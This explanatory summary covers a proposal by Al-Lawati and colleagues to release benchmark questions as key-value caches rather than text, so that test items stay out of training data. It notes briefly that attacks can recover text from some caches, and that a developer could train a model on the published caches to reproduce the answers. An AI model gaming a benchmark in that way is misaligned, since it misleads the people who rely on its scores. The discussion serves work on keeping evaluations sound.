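When a language model reads a question, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer and stores them in a cache. To write an answer, it needs only this cache and the last token's activations at the second-to-last layer, whereas ordinary training needs the question's text. Al-Lawati and colleagues therefore propose publishing the cache, these activations and the correct answer, but not the text.

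This works only if recovering the text from the cache is impractical and a model gives about the same answers from the cache as from the text. Other models must also be able to use a cache that one model produced. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest converting the cache with a mathematical mapping between the two models' internal representations, but the conversion may introduce errors, so a low score could reflect a bad conversion instead of a weak model.

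Researchers have already recovered text from the caches of some models, although the attacks work much less well on newer designs. Storage is a smaller problem. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, but compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. The format suits single questions better than long conversations or tasks where an agent's actions change what it sees next.

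The proposal also raises the problem of trust again, because nobody can read the published questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest releasing a sample in plain text and checking that models score the same on the original and encoded versions of existing benchmarks. A developer might still train a model to produce the published answers from the published caches, so the format would protect better against accidental leaks than against cheating, and it would not prevent tuning. The test would not work for small classifiers built on models such as DeBERTa, which process a whole text at once and do not use a cache of this kind.
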